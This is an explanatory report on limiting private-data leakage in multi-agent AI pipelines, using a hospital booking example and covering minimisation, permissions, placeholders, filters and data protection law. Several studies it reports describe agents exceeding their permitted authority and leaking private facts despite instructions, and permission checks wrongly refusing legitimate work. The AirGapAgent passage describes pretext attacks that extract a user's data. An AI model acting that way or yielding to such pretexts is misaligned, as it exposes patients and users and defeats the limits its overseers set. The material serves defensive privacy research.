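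Most of the leakage occurred in the first three rounds, so shortening a long debate would prevent little of it. Dates, times and places leaked most readily, while regulated identifiers such as social security numbers hardly leaked.

Keeping agents further from the one that holds private data offers little protection if they can get the data by another route. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared two frameworks on the same two-level hierarchy. With AutoGen, private data reached the added agents in 34.0% of runs where at least one was directly linked to the agent that had it, but in 2.8% of runs where all were further away. With LangGraph, the rates were 55.9% and 60.3%. The researchers suggest that LangGraph's shared state keeps earlier information available to later agents, whereas AutoGen's agents have to repeat it in each message. A diagram of which agents message each other can therefore understate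 how far private data spreads.

### Shared memory, caches and retained data

An agent that serves several people can mix up their data. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this context leakage. It cites tests in which models summarising multi-party meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite instructions to protect it. If a hospital agent handled two patients in the same conversation, it could mention one patient's medication in a message to the other.

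Saving information between conversations makes such mix-ups possible long after the original task. In *PiSAs* (2026), a set of 265 scenarios with several users, memory helped agents judge what was appropriate for a task but caused more information to pass between users. Giving users separate data and agents reduced violations, mainly because the agents shared less overall, including useful information.

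Caches can also expose one user's data to another. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug in the software it used to cache user information let some people see the titles of other users' conversations. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. That cache stored account information, unlike the key-value cache that lowers the price of repeated input. If customers share a key-value cache, an unusually fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent a request with the same opening text.

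Data that a provider keeps after a task is finished remains at risk. If the 1% chance of a breach is per year, a holder that keeps the data for ten years has a 9.6% chance of a breach, compared with less than 0.1% for one that deletes it after 30 days. A pipeline may leave several copies with different deletion dates, such as a conversation on the provider's server, a transcript on an employee's computer and a trace in the hospital's logs.

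A court order can also override a provider's deletion policy. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered many ChatGPT users and developers, but not those with a zero-retention agreement. Until OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended that September, a hospital without such an agreement could not have relied on the company's usual 30-day deletion.

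## Limiting what each agent and provider can see

The most direct way to protect the hospital's patient is to decide what each agent needs and have ordinary code withhold the rest, because an agent can't reveal a diagnosis it has never received. But withholding too much can make the pipeline fail.

### A smaller handoff for the hospital

In the original design, the record agent writes a free-text summary, and the insurance and booking agents read all of it. In the new design, the record agent fills in fixed fields, and code passes the next agent only the fields on that agent's list.

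| Field | Insurance agent | Booking agent | Confirmation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan number and procedure code | Yes | No | No |
| Time preference | No | Yes | No |
| Approval | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diagnosis and medication | No | No | No |
| Date and place of the booking | No | Yes | Yes |

The booking agent now gets a name, a time preference and an approval. The approval contains the two clinics that the plan covers, the last acceptable date and a code for the type of visit. The calendar software uses the code to find suitable slots and returns only times and places, because a slot labelled "orthopaedics" would reveal part of what the code hides. The blood thinner now appears in one of the eight model calls, whereas before it appeared in six.

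*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) tested an early form of this design on a personal assistant. One model, the minimiser, reads the user's task and selects the personal data needed for it. A second model talks to the outside party and sees only that selection. The user sets the task before the conversation starts, so the outside party can't influence the selection.

The researchers then had the outside party invent pretexts for requesting the user's data, such as needing it to save the Earth from an alien invasion. After a single such message, an ordinary Gemini Ultra assistant protected 45% of private data, down from 94%. AirGapAgent protected 97%, but was slightly less useful. It still relied on a model to select the data from a profile of labelled facts. Later researchers applied the same separation to messages between agents, which are often free text and may have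 several readers with different access rights.

### Why "keep this private" is a weak safeguard

An instruction to keep a fact private can get lost in a handoff, and the next agent can ignore it even if it arrives. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested both failures in 36 scenarios, such as scheduling and medical administration. When agents had to summarise a conversation in 25 words, they kept nearly all the facts needed for the task but dropped 25% to 39% of the privacy rules, depending on the model. In a separate check, agents added a rule in only 3 of 40 handoffs that began without one.

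The wording of the rule also affected how often GPT-5-mini revealed the private fact. The model revealed it in 44 of 48 outputs with no rule, 35 with the hint "use discretion", 6 with a polite request not to disclose it, and 2 with an explicit prohibition.

Suppose a handoff loses a quarter of the rules, and the next agent reveals 92% of facts without a rule and 4% of those with one. It then reveals 0.25 × 92% + 0.75 × 4% = 26% of the private facts. Even if it obeyed every surviving rule, it would still reveal 23%. A stronger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A leading model leaked in only 1 of 48 outputs when it could read the whole conversation, but it lost about as many rules as the other models when it had to summarise the conversation in 25 words.

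The researchers compared several remedies. Each cell in the table gives the figure for GPT-5-mini first and DeepSeek-R1-32B second. The leak figures include only leaks found by searching for known private phrases.

| Safeguard | Outputs with a leak | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to preserve privacy rules | 20% / 15% | 99.7% / 98.6% |
| Deletion of listed private phrases | 0% / 0% | 99.8% / 99.7% |
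| Label on each fact naming its permitted readers | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| The same labels, 10% of them wrong | 8% / 8% | 94.8% / 97.9% |
| The same labels, 30% of them wrong | 23% / 31% | 90.6% / 86.5% |

Deleting phrases looks perfect partly because the test searched for those same phrases. Two outside reviewers who read for meaning agreed that 10 of 130 outputs contained a leak. For example, an agent might leave out the name of an illness but still mention a medical condition.

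The labels came from the researchers' own annotations, so the perfect result is an upper bound. The labels were also passed along with the facts, and a third model, Qwen3-32B, still leaked in 4 of 48 outputs. If code reads the label and removes the fact before the handoff, the next agent can't leak it. But code can't correct a wrong label. When the researchers reversed the labels, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48 outputs. The hospital's main task is therefore to list the permitted readers correctly.

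### Permissions for each agent

A small handoff protects little if the booking agent can open the patient's record itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a developer can limit an agent. For the booking agent, they could work like this:

- It has the calendar tool but not the record tool.
- It can reserve a slot only once an approval exists.
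- It can book only for this patient and only at the two approved clinics.
- The calendar returns free times without other patients' names.
- Any subagent it starts gets only the access its part of the job requires.

These limits also have to cover shared files and login details, or an agent can get around them.

Training can make agents less likely to exceed their permissions. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. In the training run they selected, the share of attempts that completed the task safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, and errors in which the agent used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Tu and Tu still recommend keeping permission checks and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach).

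Permission checks can also block legitimate work. *Authorization Architectures* recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented. If the hospital's check rejects a clinic that the plan covers, the patient may wait longer with no privacy benefit.

### Placeholders for names and numbers

With placeholders, the booking agent doesn't even need the patient's real name:

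1. Code on the hospital's server finds each identifier and replaces it with a placeholder, such as PATIENT_1. The same value always gets the same placeholder.
2. The server keeps the table that links placeholders to real values.
3. The agents send only placeholders to the model provider.
4. When the calendar needs the real name, code checks that the placeholder is valid and inserts the name outside the model.
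5. Code restores the name in the patient's confirmation.

Each step can fail, starting with detection. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) tested software that recognises names and common formats. The software left 15.3% of private items wholly or partly visible in texts full of ordinary personal data, and 95.0% in texts that identified people indirectly, such as by a job title and a spouse's employer. Rare combinations of facts create the same problem for the hospital.

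A placeholder can also remove information that the agent needs. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) found that replacing file paths and passwords in programming tasks with generic labels nearly always caused failure. SlotGuard's replacements kept the useful structure, so a path still looked like a path and a fake password had the format of the real one. The table shows success on 200 tasks.

| Model | Original text | Generic labels | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
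|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

In separate privacy tests, SlotGuard removed every part the researchers had marked as sensitive in 9,229 file paths, and all 852 planted passwords and similar secrets. The data were artificial and contained no medical records, but the point about structure probably applies to those too. For example, a booking form that accepts only valid dates would reject the placeholder DATE_1 as a date of birth.

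The last step fails if the model changes or drops a placeholder. *PromptGraph* (2026) leaves altered or invented placeholders as they are to avoid inserting private data in the wrong place. In one Russian-language test in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026), restoration failed in 9 of 380 answers from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The hospital's code should therefore hold back any confirmation that still contains a placeholder or lacks an expected one.

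### Filters on internal messages

If agents must exchange free text, a filter can inspect each message on the way. Ogundoyin and Ikram built one called RECONS, which looks for private values, checks whether the receiving agent is allowed to have them, and then passes, disguises, rewords or deletes each one. They tested it on 405 scenarios that they had not used to develop it.

| Filter | Forbidden values that got through | Permitted values that arrived |
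|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a common privacy tool | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Deletion of every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.3% | 94.1% |

Without a filter, 96.7% of the forbidden values got through. RECONS blocked about as many as simple deletion did, but was better at letting permitted values through. That advantage was measured on only 303 permitted values from 10 scenarios, and the researchers did not measure whether the agents completed their tasks. The filter El Yagoubi and colleagues tested slightly reduced task completion.

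Detection was the main weakness of RECONS. The detector had missed 95.5% of the forbidden values that leaked. The leakage rate was 55.7% for values whose sensitivity depends on their meaning, such as diagnoses and legal strategies, compared with 23.3% for fixed-format identifiers. Before tuning, the detector found 85% of fixed-format values in messages between agents but only 39% of those in tool arguments.

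Fixed fields avoid much of this problem because a diagnosis has its own field, so code doesn't have to search for it. A "notes" field would bring the problem back, so the hospital should filter it or leave it out.

### Separate memories and short retention

An agent that remembers earlier patients needs separate stores for private and shared information. *AIM* (2026) describes memory software that applies access rules when it searches the store, so a search for one user can't return another user's private memories. But a model first decides which memories are private, so a mistake could still put a patient's diagnosis in the shared store.

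*GateMem* (2026) tests shared memories in 91 long conversations with several people. Its 2,218 checks cover whether permitted users get the information they need, whether others are kept out, and whether deleted information stays deleted. These three goals consistently conflicted in the systems tested, and *GateMem* concludes that the systems are far from reliable enough for institutions.

Deleting data soon after use shortens the time in which it could be stolen or obtained by court order, but deleting it too early can break a task. Agyemang and colleagues' software keeps its placeholder table only in working memory and discards it after each request. If the program crashes, nobody can restore the names in the reply. The hospital's pipeline makes several calls per booking, so it must keep the table until the confirmation goes out. It can then delete the table and any copies of the prompts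 it no longer needs.

### Keeping the text from the model provider

The record agent still has to read all forty pages. If it runs on a commercial provider's model, the provider receives the record too, whatever the later agents see.

#### Local models

The hospital could run the record agent on its own server and send only the fixed fields to agents on commercial models. Agyemang and colleagues tested a related approach, in which a small local model answered simple requests and passed the rest to the cloud. This approach kept 94% of the requests full of personal data on the local machine, but only 38% of those involving company code. When the researchers also replaced identifiers and reworded what they sent out, 0.6% of the private items in the personal-data requests remained visible.

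They did not test answer quality. A weaker local model may make more mistakes, such as naming the wrong knee, so a source lookup would be more useful in this design.

#### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory so that the server's operator can't read it. The hardware also issues a signed report of the software it is running, and the hospital can check this report before sending any data.

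The slowdown from confidential computing can be small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that protected H100 graphics processors handled 4% to 8% less work per second. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured losses of about 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with standard set-ups. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, though they compared the same machine with protection on and off.

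Most of the avoidable slowdown came from sending work to the graphics processor in small pieces, since each submission took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In an artificial test with about 181 submissions per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long, compared with 1.04 times when the software sent the whole step at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) also found higher overhead for short inputs and small batches, so a pipeline that makes many short calls may slow down more than a busy server with large batches.

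Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not test whether the protection withstands attacks. Protected hardware also does not stop agents from oversharing with each other, because the model running on it still reads the patient's data and can pass it on.

#### Encrypted computation

With fully homomorphic encryption, the provider's server computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. The hospital encrypts the input and decrypts the result, so the provider never sees either. Reading a 128-token input, before generating any output, took 366.4 seconds on one H100 in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time for this step, with an input of the same length, to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

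Ye and colleagues reported that a similar model took 0.43 seconds to read 3,000 tokens of unencrypted text. Encrypted reading on one processor is therefore roughly 5,000 times slower per token, although the tests used different set-ups and input lengths. If the forty-page record has 20,000 tokens, reading it at You and colleagues' single-processor rate would take about four hours. The hospital would also have to decrypt every tool request before running the tool. For now, a local model or protected hardware is the realistic choice for the record agent.

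### Where privacy and reliability conflict

Removing context can cause the same failures as a careless summary. Suppose the clinic wants a blood test before any visit by a patient on blood thinners. A booking agent that isn't told about the medicine will skip the test unless the record agent sends it a booking requirement, such as "reserve a blood test first". The field list therefore has to include the practical consequences of a diagnosis even when it leaves out the diagnosis.

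A low leakage rate can result from lost information. When Wang, Goyal and colleagues passed summaries through three handoffs, some later agents leaked less because the summaries had lost both the private fact and its privacy rule. This would look like an improvement in a test that counts only leaks, so developers should also measure task success on the same runs.

Checks also take time. If a model inspects each of the hospital's three handoffs, the pipeline makes eleven calls instead of eight. Xia and Park's rule-based replacement took about 14 microseconds per agent turn, while their optional model-based detector took 742 milliseconds. Code should handle identifiers with a fixed format, and the slower model should handle only text that needs interpretation.

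The conflict is sharpest for traces, because a full trace helps a developer find the step that caused a failure but also stores every prompt and tool result. Consistent placeholders partly solve this. If "right knee" becomes SITE_1 and "left knee" becomes SITE_2, a trace that changes from SITE_1 to SITE_2 shows where the mistake happened without revealing the body part. The hospital can keep the table that maps placeholders to the original terms in a more restricted system and delete it sooner. Placeholders won't reveal a fact that the detector missed or a misunderstanding in free text, so some investigations will still need the original. Keeping full traces only for failed runs, and only for a short time, limits the personal data at risk.

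### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places the main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data (here, the hospital). Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. It also limits how long the controller may keep data in identifiable form and requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance. The hospital therefore needs some records of what its agents did but can't justify keeping every trace indefinitely. The GDPR still applies to data with placeholders while the hospital holds the table that reverses them.

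Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into a system's design. By default, the system may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit applies to the amount of data, the extent of its use, how long it is stored and who can access it. The controller may take cost, risk and available technology into account. Fixed fields are cheap and widely available, so a hospital would struggle to justify sending the full summary to every agent.

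Article 28 covers processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. A model provider is normally a processor when it runs the hospital's agents. The hospital needs a contract requiring the provider to follow the hospital's documented instructions and to delete or return the data when the service ends. The provider may bring in another processor only with the hospital's written authorisation.

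In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the health-data law HIPAA requires hospitals and their contractors to make reasonable efforts to limit health information to the minimum necessary. This standard doesn't apply when a healthcare provider requests or receives information for treatment, so a surgeon can receive the full record. It does apply to the query to the insurer, which concerns payment.

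The treatment exception doesn't give every agent in the hospital unrestricted access. For internal use, the rule requires a hospital to identify which members of its workforce need which kinds of information. These provisions were written for people, and how they apply to a software agent is open to interpretation. Giving the booking agent the same access as a human booking clerk would be a cautious approach.

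European law is also unsettled on handoffs within one system. The GDPR's definition of processing includes use and transmission, so it covers messages between agents. But the GDPR defines a "recipient" as a person or organisation, and an agent is neither, so a message between two of the hospital's own agents arguably has no new recipient. It is unclear whether the hospital must justify each message separately or can assess the whole pipeline as one operation. The law is clearer if a handoff sends data to another company, which needs its own legal basis or a processor contract. If the data leaves the EU, the rules on international transfers also apply.

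Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has published guidance on agents that Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, described as the first so elaborate from a European authority. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) explains how to manage the particular features of agents but does not assess whether any specific system complies. According to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026), the AEPD considers that adding agents usually changes how an organisation processes data and requires a compliance review. The article's title suggests checking every call, but the article also reports that the AEPD treats agents as a means of processing data, which could support assessing the pipeline as a whole.

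Other regulators have said less. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published early views in January 2026, but the report is expressly not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. In May, the ICO (2026) included dedicated guidance on agents in its plans for 2026/27. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national authorities, has worked with the European Commission on guidelines about how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the guidelines' publication date as 2026.
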